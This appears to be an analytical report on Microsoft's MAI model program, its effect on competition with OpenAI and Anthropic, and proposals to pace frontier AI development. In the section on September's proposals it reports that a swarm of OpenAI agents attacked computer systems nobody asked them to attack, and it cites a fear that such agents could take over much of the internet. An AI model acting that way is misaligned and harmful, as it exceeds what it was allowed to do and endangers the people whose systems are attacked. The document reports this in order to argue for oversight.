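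MAI has made more progress in GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. Nadella told investors in July that millions of developers had used MAI-Code-1-Flash there, and that they accepted more of its code while it used 10 percent fewer tokens in the median case (Microsoft). But that count could include developers who used it only once, and the same developers could still choose OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for harder work.

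So Microsoft has moved some work from both companies to its own models. But the bigger changes in Office since 2025 were a shift towards Anthropic and then a partial shift back to OpenAI, and Microsoft could have made both changes without training any models. In Copilot, MAI has to compete with OpenAI models that cost Microsoft only the computing power to run them.

### How Microsoft makes its suppliers compete

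By October, 90 percent of Copilot queries used an automatic mode that chooses a model for each task, as Millward (2026) reported in CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*. A Microsoft language model makes the choice, looking for the cheapest model that can do the job well. Nadella told investors that this makes models compete for every prompt. On the same call, Microsoft promoted Copilot Fusion as offering frontier-level quality at up to 77 percent lower cost, according to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*. The number of Microsoft cloud customers building with models from several companies also rose fivefold in the first seven months of 2026.

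Microsoft doesn't need its own frontier model to put this kind of pressure on prices. If OpenAI's and Anthropic's models can both do a task, the automatic mode favours the cheaper one, and Microsoft could have built that mode while buying every model it used. MAI adds another low-priced option for the easier tasks.

This competition can be fierce without any change in what AI can do. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer charges 10 cents for each of 100 tasks and earns $10. Microsoft then offers an MAI model that does the 70 easiest tasks for 4 cents each. If the developer keeps its price, it loses those tasks and earns $3. If it matches the new price on everything, it keeps all 100 tasks but earns $4. Customers save a lot of money either way.

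If the developer kept its price, all its income now comes from the 30 hardest tasks, so it has a strong reason to build a better model but less money to do it. Price competition could therefore speed up capability research, slow it down or have no effect on it.

Within Copilot, only Anthropic has much income to lose to Microsoft's own MAI models. OpenAI faces pressure from MAI's sales elsewhere. SAMexpert's *Not a Divorce, a Hedge* notes that Microsoft offers the models through Foundry and independent services such as OpenRouter, Fireworks and Baseten.

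### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

OpenAI's biggest documented change was where it sells its models. In April 2026, its chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told staff in a memo that the Microsoft partnership had "limited our ability to meet enterprises where they are". Many of those enterprises were on Bedrock, Amazon's service for AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026). Amazon had recently announced a $50 billion investment in OpenAI. Two weeks after the memo, the revised contract let OpenAI sell on any cloud, although its products still launch first on Microsoft's by default.

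Dresser cited access to customers, which OpenAI would have wanted even if MAI didn't exist. OpenAI also told investors that its business could suffer if Microsoft changed or ended the partnership, though a spokesperson called this a standard legal risk factor (The Standard's *OpenAI warns Microsoft ties pose risk ahead of potential IPO CNBC reports*). Microsoft's effort to build its own models may have made OpenAI more eager to find other partners, but this is a guess.

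Anthropic moved closer to Microsoft even as Microsoft set out to build its own frontier models. In November 2025, the month the Superintelligence Team launched, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic committed to buying about $30 billion of Azure capacity. Microsoft recorded a $3.2 billion gain on the investment in the quarter to June 2026.

Tech Times' *Microsoft Built Its Own AI To Depend On OpenAI And Anthropic Less* (2026) argues that having its own model should also give Microsoft leverage in negotiations with both companies. That is plausible, but Microsoft's latest contract with OpenAI came five weeks before MAI-Thinking-1, so any effect is more likely to appear in the next one. It is also unclear whether OpenAI now shares less research with Microsoft. OpenAI held details back even before the October 2025 contract, but this November it let Microsoft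 publish results on its own internal test, which suggests relations are not too bad.

There is no documented case of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google cutting a price because of an MAI model. OpenAI was selling GPT-6.1 Sol for about an eighth of Opus 5.5's price before MAI Code 2 went on sale. Rivals have had only a few weeks to respond to MAI Code 2 and may still cut prices.

Release dates are even harder to interpret. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models appeared on a marketplace the day after Microsoft's November launch, but OpenAI couldn't have trained them in a day, so at most it moved the release date in response. Such coincidences are also common. If three laboratories each release a major model every two months, at unrelated times, the chance that at least one release falls in the week after any given Microsoft launch is about 30 percent, and within two weeks it is about half. Developers were already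 releasing models faster before Microsoft arrived, which makes such coincidences even more likely.

No executive at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google appears to have publicly named Microsoft's models as a reason for hurrying. The evidence that Microsoft has reacted to these companies is better. When Anthropic launched Cowork, an agent for office tasks, in January 2026, Microsoft's product leaders told colleagues that it looked like a competitor to Copilot, according to a report by The Information that Parekh quoted. Microsoft later built a similar product called Copilot Cowork. Fortune (2026) reported that GitHub Copilot had lost its lead, first to the startup Cursor and then to Anthropic's Claude Code.

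Microsoft did once make a leader hurry, but with OpenAI's technology. In February 2023 it launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine that ran on GPT-4. Nadella said of Google, "I want people to know that we made them dance." Google had announced its own chatbot, Bard, the day before the launch. ChatGPT had been alarming Google for two months by then, so Microsoft was only part of the reason Google hurried. A year later, Google's share of searches had barely moved. Still, the episode suggests that Microsoft was already competing in products while it bought its models, so MAI can't be the reason for all the pressure Microsoft puts on its rivals.

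### Four earlier entrants

Other companies' histories give some idea of what might happen next. The table shows the time from each developer's founding, or the restart of its model program, to its first release that came close to the frontier. For Amazon, the end point is the first release meant as a serious competitor.

| Developer | Start | First close approach | Time taken | What it brought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
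| xAI | March 2023 | Grok 3, February 2025 | 23 months | Very fast construction of data centres |
| DeepSeek | July 2023 | R1, January 2025 | 18 months | Free weights, a published method and very low prices |
| Amazon | August 2023 | Nova, December 2024 | 16 months | A large cloud business and its own chips |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | June 2025 | Muse Spark, April 2026 | 9 months | Record pay for researchers |
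| Microsoft AI | March 2024 | MAI-Base-2, October 2026 | 31 months | Office, Windows and rights to OpenAI's models |

Some of these entrants came closer to the frontier than others. Grok 3 ranked first on LMArena, and R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1. Muse Spark placed in the top five in tests by Artificial Analysis. Nova was cheap but clearly behind the leaders, and MAI-Base-2 isn't yet a finished product. Meta and Amazon had also trained large models before they reorganised, which partly explains why they took so little time. Microsoft took 11 months, counted from the formation of its Superintelligence Team.

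Elon Musk's xAI had the clearest effect on competition for computing power. In 2024 it built a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia chips in Memphis in about four months. That autumn, The Information reported that OpenAI's leaders worried about falling behind xAI in computing power and thought Microsoft was too slow to supply more. xAI had given OpenAI a reason to look for other suppliers, even though it had not trained a leading model.

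In May 2024 DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory started by a hedge fund, released a model called V2 at very low prices. Within about two weeks, Alibaba had cut the price of one of its models by 97 percent and Baidu had made two of its own free. None of those models was at the frontier, and the price war, though severe, did not improve the best available capabilities.

The second reaction was to R1, which cost about 4 percent as much to use as o1 and which anyone could download. A week after the release, Sam Altman wrote that it was "invigorating to have a new competitor" and that "we will pull up some releases". The head of a leading laboratory had named a rival and said he would move faster because of it, and this kind of evidence is missing for Microsoft.

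But the effect on release dates may have been small even then. OpenAI released its next reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January 2025, but Altman had said on 17 January, three days before R1 came out, that it was a couple of weeks away. OpenAI did soon start showing users more of o3-mini's reasoning, as R1 did. DeepSeek also affected what other developers could build. *Microsoft strikes out on its own* mentions that Microsoft released MAI-DS-R1, its own fine-tuned version of R1.

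Meta's clearest effect was on researchers' pay. Its offers led OpenAI to revise its pay months before Meta released a competitive model. Meta then got close to the frontier faster than the other entrants, which suggests that a rich company can become competitive within a year by spending heavily. This is weaker evidence about whether the frontier moves faster, since many of the people Meta hired were already working on it.

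Amazon's Nova models seem to have drawn no comparable reaction. Amazon advertised them as at least 75 percent cheaper than the best models of similar ability on its cloud, where it also sold Anthropic's models. Anthropic remained a close partner, and OpenAI later took money from Amazon too. Neither company seems to have seen Amazon's own models as much of a threat.

Four entrants are too few to give a reliable average, and we can't observe how 2025 would have gone without DeepSeek. Companies tend to enter when progress already looks fast, so their arrival may not be what speeds it up. These four are also the ones people remember. Inflection set out to build leading models too, but Microsoft hardly tracked it as a rival. A fuller list would include more companies like Inflection, making the typical entrant look less influential.

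### Whether Anthropic's founding sped up the race

People have argued longest about Anthropic. Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, left with several colleagues to start it in 2021, saying they wanted to put safety first. Critics say the founders gave OpenAI its most dangerous rival.

Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) argued that some safety problems appear only in very capable models, so a laboratory has to build such models to study them. It also argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for developers who worry about the dangers to be among the leaders, where they can influence the others. Anthropic also pointed to its restraint with the first version of Claude, which it trained in the spring of 2022 and used for safety research instead of releasing. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT that November started the public boom.

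Defenders can also point to Anthropic's influence on other companies' safety rules. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that tied stricter precautions to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so the following May. On this view, a careful entrant can lead its rivals to compete on caution as well as speed.

The critics' best evidence is the launch of ChatGPT. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in 2023 that, after rumours spread inside OpenAI that Anthropic was building a chatbot, OpenAI's leaders told staff to launch one within weeks. If that is right, Anthropic's restraint didn't prevent a race, because the rumour was enough to make OpenAI hurry. Anthropic later showed less restraint. In a 2023 pitch to investors, which TechCrunch obtained, it predicted that the companies with the best models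 in 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which beat GPT-4 on most common tests. The release angered people who believed Anthropic had promised not to advance the frontier.

Timing weakens the evidence on both sides. OpenAI already had the technology for ChatGPT and was preparing GPT-4, so it would probably have released a popular chatbot soon anyway. OpenAI and Google also had another reason to write their safety frameworks, because the British government had asked leading developers to publish their policies before its AI summit in November 2023.

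The two sides also use different baselines. Critics tend to compare what happened with a world in which Anthropic's founders did no frontier work, but the founders had been building OpenAI's largest models, and many would presumably have carried on. They might have made OpenAI more careful, or just more capable. The critics have a stronger argument about money. Anthropic raised billions from Amazon, Google and others, and it is hard to believe that all of it would otherwise have paid for frontier training at OpenAI.

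Anthropic's founding probably sped up the race, though nobody can measure by how much. It may not have been a mistake, since the company's safety research and policies may have been worth some acceleration. The Atlantic's account shows that a rival can react to a model before its public release. OpenAI could be reacting internally to Microsoft's MAI now, without a price cut or announcement.

### Which case Microsoft resembles

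So far, Microsoft looks most like Amazon. Both run huge clouds, design chips, own stakes in leading laboratories and sell those laboratories' models alongside cheaper ones of their own. Gao (2026) writes in *Behind Microsoft's AI strategy to sharpen platform edge* that Microsoft presents itself as the place where customers choose among many models, and no longer talks about AI as a race to build the best one. In April, Nadella told investors that Microsoft's own models were meant to "differentiate our high-value copilots and agents" and reduce the cost of providing them (Microsoft). A company with those aims can do very well from OpenAI's and Anthropic's progress.

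Microsoft can put a model in front of nearly every office worker, which is the advantage xAI and DeepSeek most obviously lacked. But this advantage counts for less than the size of Office suggests, because most of those workers don't yet pay for Copilot. In May, fewer than 4.5 percent of Microsoft 365's 450 million customers, or about 20 million people, paid for it, Fortune reported. Even the 30 million seats in July would be under 7 percent. Many of the buyers were getting 20 to 40 percent off the $30 monthly price, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026).

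Suleyman's ambitions go well beyond Amazon's early ones. Microsoft would be more like Meta if it started outbidding rivals for researchers, or like xAI if it gave MAI a much larger share of its chips. DeepSeek is the most interesting comparison, because Altman responded to R1 even though it was a few months behind OpenAI's work. Evidently a lab that is behind can still get noticed if its model is good enough and far cheaper.

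Microsoft would probably find it harder to cause the kind of shock that DeepSeek did. Few people outside the industry had heard of DeepSeek, which gave its model away and seemed to have built it with far less money than its rivals. Everyone expects Microsoft to spend heavily, and OpenAI knows more about Microsoft, its partner, than it knew about DeepSeek. Rivals are most likely to react visibly to the first general reasoning model built on MAI-Base-2. If that model performs nearly as well as the leaders' current models and is priced about the same as MAI Code 2, OpenAI and Anthropic will have to decide whether to cut their own prices, bring forward their next releases or leave the most price-sensitive customers to Microsoft.

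## What one more developer does to agreements on pace

OpenAI and Anthropic could also respond to new competition by agreeing with the other developers to slow down. Senior people at both companies proposed this in autumn 2026. Microsoft's program affects the chances of such an agreement because Microsoft would have to take part too.

### Consent, checking and trust

An agreement to slow down needs every serious developer's consent. Someone then has to check that each is complying, and each has to trust the checks on the others enough to hold back. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each developer has a 90 percent chance of agreeing and, once it has joined, a 5 percent chance each year of secretly breaking the terms. If those chances are independent, a sixth developer has these effects:

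| | Five developers | Six developers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that all of them agree | 59% | 53% |
| Chance that at least one cheats within a year | 23% | 26% |
| Pairs that have to trust each other | 10 | 15 |

The first row probably overstates the problem, because companies are more willing to sign when others have signed. An inspector everyone trusts would also help a lot, since six developers would then need six relationships with the inspector instead of fifteen with one another.

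The greater danger is a developer that stays out of the agreement and keeps going at full speed. While the others slow down, it can catch up, take their customers and hire researchers who want to move faster. Companies that expect this may not sign.

If Microsoft only bought models, an agreement on pace would constrain it mostly through its suppliers. If OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, the models in Copilot would improve more slowly too, whether or not Microsoft agreed. This constraint would be loose, since Microsoft's licence lets it train OpenAI's models further. Until October 2025, the contract with OpenAI also capped the compute Microsoft could use to train a model, which had much the same effect as a pacing agreement for one company. The limits that remain don't apply to models Microsoft trains from scratch, so anyone seeking a slowdown now has to persuade Microsoft separately.

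Microsoft's independence also makes it less suitable for checking whether OpenAI is complying with an agreement on pace. Frontier training takes place in a few enormous data centres, and a cloud company can see roughly how much computing power each customer uses, so Microsoft could have helped with this if it had no large models of its own. It would never have been neutral, given its stake in OpenAI, but OpenAI now has an additional reason to object, because a competitor would be inspecting its training runs.

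### The proposals of September

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was already arguing for an industry slowdown in early September, as Constantin (2026) reported in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), published a much more detailed plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

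Amodei doesn't want to halt training. He wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever others did.
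2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Microsoft's program affects the first two steps. Evaluators would need access to one more company's training runs, and the second step would need one more company's agreement. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. Competitors that agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel, even if their motive is safety.

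Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's proposal to slow the race, according to Karpf (2026) in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. Karpf, a critic of the plan, asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning when Amodei made the proposal. Companies behind the leader have good reason to take the second objection seriously, because if everyone slows down by the same proportion, the leader stays ahead.

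### The accord Microsoft didn't sign

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The signers were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI.

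Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Stan (2026) reported in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, both attended the White House lunch where the executives agreed on the text. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had circulated a draft beforehand. He told reporters that it was meant as a start and that the whole industry could join.

This explains why Microsoft is missing from the White House's December list. On 3 December, the administration's AI task force met the six signers and agreed on deadlines with them. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by the end of the year, each company has to form an internal team and hire an external auditor, both to monitor the safety of its models. Dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to *White House says AI labs will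 hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Companies that miss a deadline still face no penalties.

It is harder to say why Microsoft didn't sign in September. The reason can't simply be that it had no leading model, because Nvidia signed and is mainly a chip maker. Microsoft and Amazon both sell the signers' models and own stakes in some of the signers, so perhaps they thought their suppliers' promises covered most of what they offered customers. That is only a guess, and the argument is much weaker for Microsoft, which was already pretraining MAI-Base-2, than it would be for a company that bought all its models.

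The new auditors will monitor the safety of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, including those that Microsoft puts in Copilot, but the accord doesn't require anyone to audit the MAI models that run beside them. The MAI models may still be examined. Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed in May to let the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test early versions of their models before release, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

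Neither arrangement limits how fast anyone trains, so Microsoft's absence from the accord has not yet weakened any limit on pace. That absence could matter more if the signers extend the accord. Altman has already suggested, in a post that thezvi quotes, that discussing log-perplexity could further the accord's goals. If the six companies turn their safety standards into limits on development, they will have to negotiate with Microsoft afterwards or go ahead without it.

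### Pachocki's limit and Suleyman's answer

The proposal Pachocki published on 22 November centres on log-perplexity, a measure of text prediction on which MAI-Base-2 scored 0.819. He suggested that developers agree not to pass a certain level until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle, described the limits as based only partly on this measure.

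Pachocki's proposal is still missing most of its terms. He didn't specify the level at which developers should stop or the safety milestone that would let them continue, as Abu-Fadel (2026) noted in *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development*. He also didn't say who would check compliance. Altman praised the essay and hoped the field would agree to common limits, but OpenAI hasn't formally adopted the proposal as company policy.

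One advantage of limiting log-perplexity instead of training compute is that developers can't use better methods to get around the limit. A METR employee quoted by thezvi made this argument, pointing out that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. If Suleyman is right that MAI-Base-2 needed a quarter of the compute used for GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, a common compute limit would let Microsoft go considerably further than OpenAI before stopping, while a log-perplexity limit would stop both at the same level of performance.

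Suleyman replied the same day, and Faisal counts Microsoft as the first laboratory to respond. Suleyman wrote that Microsoft would "fully support OpenAI's transparency initiative" and promised to share its pretraining progress on a common test set. He did not name a level at which Microsoft would stop, or say that it would accept one. So Microsoft has agreed to be measured, which an agreement on pace requires, but not to a limit that would slow anyone down.

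Microsoft also gave up fairly little through his support. Pachocki wrote that publishing OpenAI's scores gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood. That information is valuable for a leader to give away, but Microsoft was behind and had a flattering result, which it would probably have wanted to publish anyway.

The comparison is still useful. Outsiders rarely see two developers' base models scored on the same text with the same tokenizer, and they wouldn't have seen this one if Microsoft had only bought models. It also adds to the pressure on other developers to publish their scores. thezvi has called on Anthropic and Google to do so, even if the numbers can't be compared across companies at first.

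Those comparisons will be harder because other laboratories use different tokenizers, so Suleyman suggested reporting future results in bits per byte. Converting a score means dividing the log-perplexity by 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) and then by the average number of bytes per token. A score of 0.819 becomes 0.295 bits per byte at four bytes per token and 0.236 at five. Two models with the same score per token can therefore differ by a fifth in how well they predict the same text.

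Bits per byte allows fair comparison between models with different tokenizers, but someone still has to keep the test. Hidden text is a fair test only if no developer has trained on it, so the results become harder to trust as more companies get a copy. Microsoft is a long-standing partner of OpenAI, but Google is unlikely to accept a test that OpenAI owns or scores that Microsoft calculates for itself. An outside body would have to hold the text and run the models, which Amodei's embedded evaluators could do.

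### How long the others could leave Microsoft out

Because Microsoft is behind, the leaders could start an agreement on pace without it. How long they could keep to it without Microsoft depends on how fast Microsoft catches up, and OpenAI's figures allow a rough estimate. Suppose the leaders agreed to stop at a log-perplexity of 0.76, about the level of OpenAI's best published result, and Microsoft refused. Microsoft would have to improve by 0.059 to match them.

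Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to OpenAI's scores and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Microsoft is 0.059 from the limit, which would take two years and eight months to cover at the older rate and about four and a half months at the newer one. Microsoft's record fits the newer rate better, since its two base models also differ by 0.059 and it announced the products built on them less than five months apart.

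A trailing developer's finished models would take longer to catch up, because the leaders could keep improving theirs after pretraining. Ivanov's results for open models imply that a limit on log-perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. If that also holds for closed models, the leaders would continue at about 52 percent of their normal speed. A developer that starts six months behind and continues at full speed would close the gap by a little under half a month each month, so it would catch up in about a year. Ivanov's range for the leaders' speed, 35 to 75 percent of normal, gives a catch-up time of nine months to two years.

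So the leaders might get most of the extra time Amodei wants without Microsoft's consent. But they would know from the start that a large competitor was gaining on them, and might abandon the limit well before Microsoft caught up. They would also be giving Microsoft time to close a gap they had spent years building. The limit would be much easier to hold if Microsoft had promised in advance to stop there too.

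Microsoft might well make that promise, because the kind of limit Pachocki proposes appeals to a developer that is behind. A limit at 0.76 would stop OpenAI immediately but let Microsoft keep improving for several months. Amodei prefers a limit on the rate of progress, which would slow Microsoft from the start and keep it behind. Suleyman's interest in Pachocki's measure is therefore weak evidence of how he would respond to Amodei's plan, especially since he has also said that American developers should go as fast as they safely can.

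The leaders have to worry about other companies besides Microsoft. In June, several Chinese developers' finished models were better than Microsoft's, and Amazon, which trains its own models, didn't sign the accord either. An agreement that could withstand competition from all of these companies could probably withstand competition from Microsoft too. But Microsoft should be easier to bring into an agreement than a Chinese developer, because it operates under American law and depends on good relations with OpenAI.

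Legislation would reduce the problem further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Such a law would apply to Microsoft whether or not Nadella wanted to sign an agreement. The extra developer would then add one more company to inspect, and American companies would no longer need to wait for one another's consent.

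### When Microsoft says it would stop

Microsoft has itself promised to stop developing AI models under certain conditions. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, it was one of 16 companies that committed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its most severe risks below agreed thresholds. Its Frontier Governance Framework, published in February 2025, applies this commitment to three kinds of capability: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations, and advanced autonomy. Microsoft promises that if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently reduce, it will pause development and deployment until it can. Suleyman told Bloomberg in December 2025 that Microsoft wouldn't keep developing a system that might run away from it.

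These commitments go further than his reply to Pachocki because they include a halt. But Microsoft decides for itself whether a risk is too large, and its decision depends on what its own models can do. While Microsoft trails the leaders, they will usually reach a dangerous capability first. A pause by Microsoft would then keep one more company from having that capability, which is valuable, but would do little to slow the frontier.

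In September 2026, Microsoft opened a public consultation on *Humanist AI in practice* (Microsoft AI, 2026), a draft code of conduct for its models. A code for how models behave only indirectly affects how quickly a company trains the next one. It could slow a release if Microsoft held back any model that failed to follow it, but other developers would need a separate promise that Microsoft would stop training when they did.
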